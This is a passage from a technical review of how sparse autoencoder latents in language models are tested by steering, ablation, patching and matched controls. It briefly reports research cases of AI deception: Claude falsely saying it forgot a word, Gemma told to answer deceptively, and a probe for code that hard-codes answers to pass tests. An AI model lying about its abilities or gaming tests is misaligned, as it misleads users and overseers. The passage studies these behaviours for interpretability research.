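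Filtering doesn't make any latent steer better. It raises the average by removing latents that steer badly, and it removes a lot of them. In the random sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 already discarded about 60% of latents, and the threshold of 0.1 behind the 0.546 must discard at least as many. Suppose 100 concepts have one matching latent each and 60 of those latents fall below the threshold. Concept recall is then at most 0.40, however well the other 40 steer. (The share lost at a particular layer may be quite different, because high output scores are concentrated in late layers.)

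The output score also works better for concepts with an obvious list of words, such as "hair". A latent that makes a model deceptive or evasive may have no such list, so it could score near zero and still control the behaviour.

Selecting latents by their activations can also miss good ones. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered with the top 100 latents by activation. When they replaced the lower half of the set with latents drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150, some of the new sets steered better. They attribute this to concept splitting, where several latents share a concept but only some get high activation scores. Adding close neighbours of the top latents usually helped, but the gains were mostly small. Success at changing sentiment rose from 59.7% to 62.7% in one Llama 2 test and from 46.9% to 47.5% in the matching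 Gemma 2 test.

### Latents that do not respond

A latent may fail a steering test because the dose was too low. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured the smallest dose that works. For each latent, they looked for the lowest strength that raised a model's refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points on 100 prompts from a safety benchmark:

minimum effective dose = smallest α for which B(α) − B(0) ≥ 0.10

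Here B is the refusal rate and α is the steering coefficient. The researchers tried eight values of α from 0.25 to 20. If none worked, they know only that the minimum effective value is above 20 or doesn't exist.

| Model | Layer | Latents tested | No response up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 100 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 100 | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 75 | 2.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 100 | 46% |
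| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 300 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 300 | 0% |

These latents were chosen because they fired more often on the safety prompts than on neutral text and because intervening on them changed the model's output at least slightly. A set chosen by activation alone would probably include more latents that don't affect the output.

The percentages also depend on the threshold. In a larger dictionary for layer 20 of the 2B model, the share without a response rose from 3% to 30% as the required increase went from 5 to 20 points. The readout matters too. Khan and colleagues detected refusals by looking for set phrases, which found only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified, so some latents may have produced refusals that the test didn't count.

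Khan and colleagues think the latents at layer 36 needed more force, since the refusal rate fell substantially when they steered at −20. But the fall could also come from damage to the output, because text that has collapsed into repetition contains no refusal phrases either. More force may also damage the text too much for the test to be useful. At layer 24 of the 2B model, the same coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force as at layer 22, and the text broke down so often that the researchers excluded the layer from their main analysis.

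A failed steering test supports only a limited statement, such as "no effect on this readout up to a dose of 20, with coherent text". If the text becomes incoherent before any effect appears, the test is inconclusive. Even if the text stays coherent, a failure doesn't show that the latent is irrelevant, because the behaviour may need a second signal that was missing from the prompt.

Khan and colleagues also found that steering tended to take effect at lower doses for latents with many similar neighbours in the dictionary, with a rank correlation of up to −0.55 between crowding and the minimum dose. Because these directions overlap, steering along one also steers partly along the others. The neighbours of easily steered latents also pointed more towards refusal than the neighbours of other latents. When a latent passes at a low dose, part of its effect may therefore come from its neighbours.

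### Forced and natural behaviour

The main objection to all these tests is that they show what a direction can do when researchers force it, but not what the model does with it without intervention. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum, Claude alternated between writing racist text and condemning itself for it. They caution that this doesn't mean the model would say such things in normal operation, since the clamp may force it to do something its training strongly discourages.

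A variant of the toy model shows that a latent can pass a steering test even if the model never uses it. Suppose the later layers favour French only when the activation's second number, h₂, exceeds 10. The French latent adds 0.8 to h₂ per unit, so at its maximum of 6 it adds 4.8. If nothing else adds to h₂, the latent never affects the output on real text. Steering at three times the maximum adds 14.4, which exceeds the threshold, so the model writes French.

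Steering can also fail to identify which latent the model was using. In another experiment, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said it had, although it cannot do this. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the reply. Clamping that latent at twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget it. Clamping a different latent, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer. Clamping either latent is enough to produce an honest reply, but neither result shows what caused the false one.

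Danilov and colleagues nevertheless prefer steering to ablation. In a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed a behaviour they knew it was tied to. They explain that the dictionary may split the information across several latents, and that the model can recover it from other token positions. Steering adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies, so redundancy doesn't hide the effect. They steer in both directions to see what a latent suppresses as well as what it promotes. For example, some latents that make prose more literary brought back the plain assistant when steered negatively.

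This is a good reply to the claim that a latent is irrelevant because ablating it did nothing, but it doesn't answer the objection about forced behaviour. Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that steering takes the model outside its normal range. Ablation has no effect and steering has a clear effect both for a latent with a backup and for the toy latent that never reaches its threshold. Negative steering doesn't separate necessity from force either, because when two latents do the same job, pushing one down by twice its peak also cancels the other's contribution.

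Patching can often distinguish these cases. Copying the latent's value from a French sentence into an English one has no effect in the threshold example, but it produces the behaviour if the latent is one of two working copies. Patching can still miss a useful latent if, as Templeton and colleagues suspect, related latents normally have to rise together. In that case, researchers can patch the whole group from the same donor sentence.

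It also helps to test a latent on replies where it is already active and the behaviour appears unprompted. Danilov and colleagues found a latent that fires in almost all stories and most role-play, but in only 4.3% of ordinary assistant conversations. It fired in 23% of conversations in which the user expressed stress. In some of the ordinary conversations where it fired, the assistant became theatrical without being asked to play a part, and steering the latent negatively moved its replies back towards the usual style. Setting the latent to zero, its usual value for the assistant, on those same replies would be a closer test of natural use than pushing it far below zero.

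## Checking that the effect belongs to the concept

Steering a latent labelled "French text" may make a model write French. If it also makes the text angrier and shifts it into the past tense, the label describes the latent badly. If steering most other latents at the same strength produces as much French, the result has little to do with this latent. A change in the readout is therefore weak evidence that the latent carries the concept until researchers have checked other concepts, other contexts and comparable edits.

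### Side effects on other concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured side effects in text where they knew every concept. A grammar generated English sentences labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other), eleven values in all. The researchers trained dictionaries on the activations these sentences produced in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

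The dictionaries did well on a correlational measure called disentanglement, which is high when each latent helps to predict only one concept. They did worse on completeness, which is high when one latent is enough to predict a concept. Probes kept improving noticeably until they used at least ten latents. Each latent therefore seemed to belong to one concept, although each concept was spread over many latents.

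For each value, the researchers then chose the latent with the largest gradient attribution and clamped it at five times its maximum, keeping the error term. Probes on the model's final layer estimated how likely each value was before and after. Write Δᵢ(j) for the absolute change in the log-probability of value j after clamping the latent for value i. The two scores are

selectivity = Δᵢ(i) / (sum of Δᵢ(j) over the values j of other concepts)

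independence = Δᵢ(i) / (sum of Δⱼ(i) over the latents for values j of other concepts)

A latent that affects many concepts has low selectivity, and independence is low when many latents affect one concept. If clamping the latent for positive sentiment changes the log-probability of positive sentiment by 2 and the log-probabilities of all the voices, tenses and domains by a total of 4, its selectivity is 2/4 = 0.5. The sums leave out other values of the same concept, because making positive sentiment more likely necessarily makes negative or neutral sentiment less likely.

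These are the results for Gemma 2 2B. A sparse shift dictionary learns from the differences between pairs of activations. The second column shows how strongly the researchers made two values, such as positive sentiment and science, go together in the dictionary's training data.

| Dictionary | Correlation in training data | Mean selectivity | Highest selectivity | Mean independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
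| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.16 | 0.21 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.06 | 0.23 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.21 | 0.21 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.01 | 0.33 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.21 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. Because that sum covers seven to nine values, the average unrelated value moves only about half as much as the target. A latent that moved everything equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. Adding a concept to the list can only lower the score, so scores from studies with different lists are not comparable.

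Using log-probabilities distorts the scores further. When a value goes from 90% to 99% likely, its log-probability rises by only 0.10, but the log-probability of an alternative that falls from 10% to 1% drops by 2.30. A target that is already likely therefore adds little to the numerator, while a similar shift in an unrelated concept can add a lot to the denominator. The scores also ignore signs, so a latent that suppressed its own concept could score as well as one that promoted it, although the targets moved in the expected direction in these experiments. Mueller and colleagues also provide a table of signed changes in log-odds, which avoids both problems.

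Mueller and colleagues checked that each probe was accurate on its own concept and at chance on the others, so the probes don't confuse the concepts on ordinary sentences. The probes may still misclassify activations that a clamp at five times the maximum has pushed far outside the normal range, so some of the interference could come from the size of the edit.

The comparison with disentanglement is also less direct than it appears, because disentanglement describes the dictionary's latents in general, while the steering scores cover only the latent with the largest attribution for each value. The experiment shows that a dictionary can look well disentangled while its most influential latents have wide side effects, but not that any single latent did well on disentanglement and badly on steering.

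### Why separate directions are not enough

It would be natural to expect two latents that write in perpendicular directions to leave each other's concepts alone. In a toy model, let the sentiment latent write along (1, 0) and the tense latent along (0, 1), and let the later layers compute

positive-sentiment log-odds = 2h₁ + h₂

past-tense log-odds = h₁ + 2h₂

Adding 1 unit of the sentiment latent raises the sentiment log-odds by 2, but it also raises the tense log-odds by 1. The sentiment and tense directions don't overlap. The later layers mix them, so inspecting the dictionary wouldn't reveal the effect on tense.

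Mueller and colleagues tested for what they call disjointness by steering two latents at once and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. In the toy model, the two latents raise the sentiment log-odds by 2 and 1 when steered separately and by 3 when steered together. In the real models, the sums predicted the joint effects with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00. They conclude that the latents act on separate subspaces but still affect each other's concepts.

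The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. In the toy model, two latents that both wrote along (1, 0) would also have additive effects, because the readout is linear. Additivity shows that the latents don't interact, which helps predict the combined effect of several edits. It doesn't show that the latents write along different directions or that either edit affects only its own concept.

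### Effects that change with the context

Even a latent that doesn't affect other concepts can have different effects on different prompts. Hoang and colleagues developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to measure this. For each prompt on which a latent fires, they run the model on the dictionary's reconstruction with and without the latent. The difference between the two sets of logits is a vector with one number for each token in the vocabulary.

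They repeat this on up to 64 prompts and compare the directions of the resulting vectors. If the average cosine similarity between pairs is high, the latent has one stable effect direction. If it is low, they look for other patterns, such as effects pointing in opposite directions along a single line, several clusters, or a space of a few dimensions.

Hoang and colleagues expected the pattern to depend on what a latent does, and they borrow two terms from programming to describe this. A value-like latent goes with fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A pointer-like latent supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. Suppose a copying latent adds 1 to the logit of the word to be copied. Removing it has these effects on three prompts:

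| Word to copy | Change in "apple" | Change in "car" | Change in "tree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| tree | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The cosine similarity between the latent's effects on any two prompts is 0, so the latent has no stable effect direction, even though it has the same function each time. If removing a latent lowered "France" by 1 on every prompt, the average similarity would be 1.

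Stable directions were rare among both pointer-like and value-like latents. The researchers tested 239 pointer-like latents, counting a latent once for each task in which it appeared. Three had a single direction, three more had effects confined to a few dimensions, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of the method's categories. Of the 10,632 value-like latents with enough data, 25 had a single direction. Some lower-dimensional structure was more common, appearing in 14% of these latents in a ReLU dictionary and 36% in a TopK one.

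The share of diffuse effects is uncertain because the uncategorised group is large. The cutoffs for each category are conventions, but single directions are so scarce that a moderately looser cutoff would probably not make them common. All the latents come from one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

A latent shouldn't fail a causal test just because its effect depends on the context. When Hoang and colleagues removed each set of pointer-like latents together, accuracy fell by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, more than with matched random sets in all twelve combinations of task and dictionary. Requiring the effect to have a fixed direction would exclude sets of latents that the model clearly relies on. Most concepts don't need a fixed direction either, since a French latent may promote "chat" in one sentence and "pain" in another, both of which are French words.

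The effect on the chosen readout should stay stable across prompts. If the readout for the copying latent is the logit of the right answer, removing the latent lowers it by 1 on every prompt. As with attribution, an average can hide opposite effects on different prompts, so a plan could require both a minimum average effect and the expected sign on, say, 90% of prompts.

Steering with the latent requires more than this, because it adds the same vector for every prompt. Hoang and colleagues suggest that fixed vectors may be unable to control operations such as copying.

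### Controls that match the edit

Research on personal data leaks shows how much a control can change a study's conclusion. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models on invented medical notes that ended with a name, a patient number, a phone number and an email address. They then tried to stop the models from reproducing these details, testing each kind of detail at three layers of each model, for a total of 36 cases. In each case, they chose the latent that most reduced the log-probability of the true detail and subtracted twice its contribution wherever it fired.

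On new data the log-probability fell by at least 0.3 in 17 cases, an apparent success rate of 47%. The researchers then repeated the edits using a random direction instead of the latent's, keeping the size of the edit the same at every token. They required the latent's effect to be at least five times as large as the control's, both on log-probability and on how far the true detail fell in the model's ranking of tokens. Only one case passed, and lowering the required ratio to two raised the total to three. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the random directions suppressed all four kinds of detail more than the chosen latent did.

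Random directions can also be too easy to beat, because most of them point where natural activations hardly vary, and later layers may respond to them weakly. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second control by writing along the decoder directions of other latents from the same dictionary. In layer 8 of Llama 3.1 8B, the latent chosen for names beat the random directions but lost to 14 of the 20 decoder directions. The only case that passed was names in layer 16 of the same model, where none of the 20 decoder directions beat the latent.

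That case also passed the other checks. The edit worked in all nine prompt formats, including Korean and JSON, and changed scores on three knowledge tests by at most one point. In two of the cases that failed, the edit lowered the model's scores on such tests by between 12 and 34 points.

Its effect was about 1,995 times that of the random control, mostly because the control changed the log-probability by only about 0.001. A ratio caused a different problem in a follow-up experiment, where Lee and colleagues measured how much of a memorised detail's advantage survived the removal of a latent. They called a latent indistinguishable from a random edit if the ratio of the two surviving advantages was between 0.5 and 2, and 97% of 150 latents met this criterion. A latent whose removal destroyed 40% of the advantage would also have met it if the random edit destroyed none, since the ratio would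 be 0.6. Reporting the raw effect and its rank among the controls is safer than reporting either ratio.

When researchers ablate control latents instead of steering along control directions, the controls also have to fire, or almost any active latent will have a larger effect. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) therefore matches controls to the target latents on how often and how strongly they fire. Ablating 26 latents tied to a model's attempts to correct itself after steering cut the rate of self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating three matched sets gave a rate of 4.2%. This matching is best done on the test prompts, because a latent that fires on 1% of web text may never fire on the 500 French sentences in the test.

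Matching the number of latents in a set doesn't match the size of the edit either, because the contributions of several latents can add up or cancel. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) gives a recipe for this. Researchers add random latents to the control set one at a time until

| ‖control contribution‖ − ‖target contribution‖ | ≤ τ × ‖target contribution‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of the summed vector and τ is the tolerance.

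Showing that a latent has a larger effect than a control of the same size does not show what the latent affects. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, strong negative steering damaged unrelated control tasks at a rate of 12.5% with one labelled latent and 20.8% with three together. Random directions of matched size caused no such damage. These latents would therefore have a larger effect than the random directions on nearly any measure of harm, so the check on other concepts is still needed.

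### Shuffled labels and many tests

Matched latents control for the edit, but not for the search that came before it. Researchers usually pick the best match out of thousands of latents, and some latent will match best even if the labels are meaningless. They can measure the effects this procedure produces when the labels carry no information by shuffling the "French" and "not French" labels among the sentences, repeating the whole search, and running the same intervention and readout on the latent it selects. Hewitt and Liang used random tags as the same kind of control for probes.

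Another version swaps concepts instead of sentences, for example by scoring the French latent on the readout for legal language. In three of the nine combinations of model and layer that Lee and colleagues tested, the search chose the same latent for names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. Swapping the labels would not have changed the choice, so the search had found nothing specific to any one kind of detail. None of these twelve cases passed the full set of criteria.

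The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. If a latent beats all K of its controls, chance alone would put it first with probability

1 / (K + 1)

With three controls this is 25%, and it takes 19 to reach 5%.

A 5% false-positive rate is acceptable when testing one latent but not when testing many. If an auditor tests one latent for each of 100 concepts and none of them is causal, about five will still pass. If the auditor tests ten latents per concept and counts the concept when any of them passes, each concept has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of a false pass, assuming the tests are independent. A dictionary with no causal latents would then have a concept recall of about 0.40.

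The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the error rate by the number of tests. For these 1,000 tests the cutoff becomes 0.00005, and reaching it by rank alone would take 19,999 controls per latent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less demanding, because it limits the expected share of false results among the passes instead of the chance of any false result. Researchers sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest rank r at which

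p ≤ 0.05 × r / m

Every latent up to that rank passes. If 30 of 100 latents pass, the cutoff is 0.015, and 66 controls per latent are enough to reach it. This method suits a recall figure because a few false passes matter less than a large share would. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or related in certain positive ways. A claim about one particular latent, such as one for deception, needs the stricter correction.

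### RAVEL, SCR and TPP

*SAEBench*, a benchmark suite by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), includes standard versions of several of these checks. Three of its metrics measure how well edits to a dictionary's latents change one concept without changing others.

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) uses facts about cities and Nobel laureates. The test encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" and copies some latent values from Tokyo to Paris. A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The cause score measures whether the country changes, the isolation score measures whether the language stays the same, and the overall score is their average. To choose which latents to copy, Karvonen and colleagues train a mask over the whole dictionary on 7,000 examples, optimizing for both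 cause and isolation.

The other two metrics come from an earlier paper, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, which can therefore use gender to guess the profession. Researchers ablate the latents most associated with gender and test the probe on a balanced set:

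SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

If ablation raises accuracy from 0.62 to 0.80 and an unbiased probe reaches 0.92, the score is (0.80 − 0.62) / (0.92 − 0.62) = 0.6. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) trains one probe for each of several related classes, such as professions, and ablates the latents most important to one class. The TPP score is the accuracy lost by that class's probe minus the accuracy lost by the others.

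RAVEL runs the model after the edit and scores its answers. SCR and TPP apply their probes directly to the dictionary's output, so no later layer processes the edit. If a latent has activation z and decoder direction d, and the probe has direction p, ablating the latent changes the probe's score by −z(d · p), which we can calculate without running the model. So although SCR and TPP ablate latents, they test how a dictionary arranges information rather than how the model uses it. In this report's terms, they are closer to correlational criteria.

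SCR and TPP also have trouble measuring what they are meant to. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested both on artificial activations built from known features. SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. At the usual setting of ten ablated latents, TPP was essentially uncorrelated with how closely a dictionary's directions matched the true ones. With 500 ablated latents, both scores fell as dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B were trained. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

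RAVEL was more repeatable. Five runs on the same dictionary gave an average overall score of 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001. But RAVEL needs real language and a real model, so Chanin couldn't compare its scores with a known truth, and they could be consistently wrong about the dictionary.

### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* asks how much of a RAVEL score depends on training. Its researchers trained ordinary dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, along with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values. In the mildest version, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the averages over three runs for one type of dictionary:

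| Dictionary | Variance explained | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 79% | 0.73 |
| Encoder frozen at random values | 48% | 0.64 |
| Decoder frozen at random values | 43% | 0.56 |

The headline comparison, 0.73 against 0.72, comes from the mildest version. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse, and the gap is larger than it seems because an edit that changes nothing already averages 0.5, scoring 0 for cause and 1 for isolation. Above that baseline, the trained dictionary gains 0.22, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder 0.06.

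The same starting point matters for the paper's other tests. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, the trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and the partly random ones scored 0.48 to 0.52. One of the Llama dictionaries scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance. These small gaps mainly show that none of the dictionaries, trained or partly random, was much use for editing.

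A decoder kept near its random start also has room to change. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to some perpendicular direction, so every latent can tilt a long way towards something useful. The encoder is free to learn as well. However, when the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.31, the score fell only to 0.68. Most of the RAVEL score is therefore available to a dictionary whose directions have barely moved from random ones.

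This is a serious problem for anyone who uses RAVEL to argue that a dictionary has found the model's own features. It is much weaker evidence about whether a particular latent carries a concept, because RAVEL doesn't test latents one at a time. When Hoang and colleagues trained a RAVEL mask to edit the countries of cities, it selected 12,900 of about 65,500 latents in a ReLU dictionary, 2,828 in a TopK one and 3,654 in a third type. Each of these sets has more directions than the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations. With that many directions to choose from, and thousands of training examples to guide the choice, even random directions can combine into a useful edit.

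Selection by such a mask is also weak evidence about an individual latent. Of the 12,900 latents in the ReLU dictionary, 40% had a measurable effect in fewer than eight of the sampled contexts. Beating matched controls on its own readout is much stronger evidence for a latent, and the frozen dictionaries don't undermine it.

*Sanity Checks* replies to a similar objection by noting that researchers usually label and steer latents one at a time, so a dictionary that works only in groups would not support those uses. That is true, but it is a reason to test single latents directly, again with the frozen dictionary as a control. Researchers would run the same search and interventions on a trained dictionary and a frozen one, and count how many concepts pass in each. If 35 of 100 passed in the trained dictionary and 20 in the frozen one, the 20 latents from the frozen dictionary would still have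 real effects on the model, but only the difference of 15 would be evidence that training had found something.

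## How correlational and causal verdicts differ across a concept list

Suppose an auditor has one dictionary and a list of 100 concepts. For each concept, the auditor looks for a latent whose activations match it. If no latent matches, the auditor takes the one with the largest gradient attribution instead. The auditor then intervenes on the chosen latent and compares the effect with controls. These results are invented:

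| | Passes intervention | Fails intervention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes activation match | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Fails activation match | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Concept recall is 0.70 under the activation match, 0.35 under the intervention, and 0.28 if a concept has to pass both.

The two tests agree on 51 concepts. Unrelated tests with the same pass rates would agree on about 44, since 0.70 × 0.35 = 24.5% of concepts would pass both and 0.30 × 0.65 = 19.5% would fail both. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

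κ = (0.51 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.125

A κ of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Here κ can't exceed 0.375, because one test passes 35 more concepts than the other, so they must disagree on at least that many. The observed κ of about 0.13 is low even against that maximum, and unrelated tests would show an association this strong about 11% of the time. The match seems to help a little, since 40% of the matched latents pass the intervention, compared with 23% of the latents that came from the gradient.

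Each cell can contain both correct verdicts and mistakes.

| Result | If both verdicts are right | If a test made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Passes both | The model uses a latent that detects the concept | The match was luck, and the edit damaged the model in general |
| Match only | The model doesn't use the latent for this readout | A backup hid the effect, the dose was too low, or the latent tracks a confounder |
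| Intervention only | The latent promotes the behaviour without detecting the concept | The edit was too strong, or the labels were poor |
| Neither | No latent in this dictionary carries the concept | Several latents share the concept, or the model couldn't do the task |

Passing both tests doesn't prove that a latent carries a concept, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that partly random dictionaries can do well at both detection and editing. Failing both is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because the result applies to one dictionary at one layer. At PolarBERT's final layer, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found no latent for depth in the detector, but at layer 2 they found one with an AUROC of 0.986.

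The information may also be in the dictionary's reconstruction error. Tiwari and colleagues examined a probe for programs that hard-code answers to pass the visible tests. Only 26% of the probe's signal was in the reconstruction and 74% was in the error, so ablating latents had almost no effect on how the probe classified the full activation.

### How many disagreements could be mistakes

If we know how often the causal test makes mistakes, we can estimate how many latents really carry their concept, meaning that the model uses them for the chosen readout. Suppose the test catches 60% of true carriers and wrongly passes 5% of other latents. If c is the share of true carriers, then

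pass rate = 0.60c + 0.05(1 − c)

and a pass rate of 35% gives

c = (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.545

So about 55 of the 100 latents are true carriers, although only 35 passed. The correction dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it when an imperfect language model grades answers.

The test passes about 33 of the 55 carriers and misses the other 22. It also wrongly passes about 2 of the 45 non-carriers. About 94% of passes are therefore correct, but about a third of the 65 failures are carriers.

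Given these figures, mistakes in the causal test can explain only part of the disagreement. Even if all 22 missed carriers are among the 42 match-only concepts, the other 20 remain unexplained. With only about 2 false passes overall, around 5 of the 7 intervention-only results should be genuine.

The activation test makes mistakes too. Suppose it catches 95% of the latents that encode their concept and wrongly passes 30% of the others. A high rate of false passes is plausible, given how many classes the untrained satellite dictionary covered. The corrected share is then

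(0.70 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.615

The raw recall figures of 0.70 and 0.35 become about 0.62 and 0.55 after correction, so most of the gap could come from test errors, though some real disagreement would remain. The activation test would have about 11 or 12 false passes. Even if those and the 22 missed carriers were all match-only concepts, about 9 of the 42 would still have latents that encode a concept the model doesn't use for this readout.

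The error rates are hard to determine. If the auditor estimates them by running the causal test on 40 known carriers and 40 known non-carriers, the interval formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues puts the share of true carriers between 32% and 80%. If the test caught only 40% of carriers, the same pass rate would imply a share of 86%, and if it caught 30%, the implied share would be 120%, which is impossible. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when a test passes carriers and non-carriers at similar rates.

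The error rates also have to carry over from the known cases to the concepts on the list. That is a strong assumption, because Hoang and colleagues found that removing the same latent can have different effects in different contexts. For language models, few latents have a known true role.

### Opposite features that share a latent

Toy models avoid this problem because researchers know the true features. Mohamed Abdessalem Bal used one in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026). The model compresses 32 features into 8 numbers, and after training it represents only 22 of the features. Bal trained dictionaries of 128 latents on the 8 numbers. For each of the 22 features, he found the latent with the closest decoder direction, ignoring sign, and counted the feature as recovered if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90.

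Bal then ablated and steered the matched latents in two dictionaries. The good dictionary uses 4 latents at a time and recovered all 22 features. The other uses 13 at a time, and Bal chose it as an example of a degraded dictionary.

The paper's headline claim is that up to 77% of the features that pass the 0.90 bar are "causally inert" in the degraded dictionary, but that figure is 17 out of all 22 features, not out of those that passed. This dictionary's reported recovery rate was only 11%, or two or three features. Bal identifies only one of the 17 inert matches as above the bar, with a cosine of 0.92. Most of the others had apparently already failed the correlational test, so the two kinds of test don't disagree about them.

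Bal later made the training fully reproducible, and the same settings then produced different dictionaries. He also ran the audit on a public dictionary for GPT-2 small.

| Dictionary | Features or concepts tested | Above the bar | Above the bar and inert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, first run | 22 | 22 | 2 |
| Degraded, rerun | 22 | 18 | 3 |
| Good, rerun | 22 | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-2 small | 83 | 7 | 1 |

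The rerun figures of 17% and 9% are the ones to use for the toy model, though they are rough because each comes from a single training run. The degraded dictionary also recovered far more features in the rerun than expected from its reported rate in the first run, so the two runs don't show the same degree of damage.

Bal calls a matched latent "inert" if it never fires when its feature is present, which the latent's activations show without any intervention. The inert counts therefore show a disagreement between two correlational criteria, one based on direction and one on activation.

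All five inert matches in the rerun have the same cause. When features are sparse, a model can save space by giving two of them opposite directions. Suppose feature A writes (1, 0) and feature B writes (−1, 0), and a latent has (1, 0) as both its encoder row and its decoder direction. Its absolute cosine similarity to each feature is 1. The latent computes 1 and fires when A is present, but when B is present it computes −1, which ReLU sets to zero.

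Ablating the latent when B is present does nothing, because the latent's activation is already zero. But adding −1 times the latent's direction to an empty activation gives (−1, 0), the same vector B produces, so the latent can steer a feature for which it never fires.

Bal found that one latent in the good dictionary was the closest match for both feature 1 and feature 8, but it fired on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8. Steering it in the negative direction raised feature 8's output by 310 times the average change in the other features. This ratio ranged from 143 to 310 across the five inert matches.

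The steering result is real, since the toy model does represent feature 8 along that line. But it is evidence about the direction, not the latent, whose activation can never be negative. The match is a mistake caused by ignoring the sign of the cosine, and keeping the sign would have exposed all five cases before any intervention. The audit also examines only the closest latent for each feature, so another latent that it did not check may fire for feature 8.

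The GPT-2 result is much weaker evidence. Bal wrote eight prompts with each concept and eight without it, and used the difference between the two sets' average activations as the concept's direction. He also lowered the cosine threshold to 0.5. With one inert latent among seven, the true rate of inert latents could be anywhere from below 1% to 58%.

In the GPT-2 test, one latent was the closest match for 8 of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal suggests that the dictionary may have too few separate directions but doesn't rule out an artefact of how he computed the concept directions. With so few prompts, those directions could share accidental differences such as sentence length. Either way, a recall figure should be reported with the number of distinct latents behind it, because several concepts can match the same one.

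### A truthfulness probe in Gemma

In September 2026, Tiwari and colleagues compared directions with behaviour in the language model Gemma 2 9B. They gave it factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". A linear probe on the model's activations separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

Two rankings of 16,384 latents, one by probe alignment and one by gradient sensitivity, had 12 latents in common among their top 100. Probe alignment is the size of the dot product between a latent's decoder direction and the probe. Gradient sensitivity is how fast the model's preference for "True" over "False" changes with the latent's activation. The overlap is small, but well above the 0.6 latents expected by chance.

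The researchers then ablated "shared" latents, which rank high on both lists, and equally large sets of other latents. The most quoted result is that ablating shared latents flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for latents aligned only with the probe and 1% for random ones. The 27% comes from a set of 54 shared latents. With 16 latents in every set, the averages over five runs were:

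| How the 16 latents were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment combined with activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings (shared) | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Probe alignment alone | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient sensitivity alone | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Latents chosen by alignment alone affected the probe about three times as much as the shared latents did, but flipped only half as many answers. A latent's alignment with a probe is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on the model.

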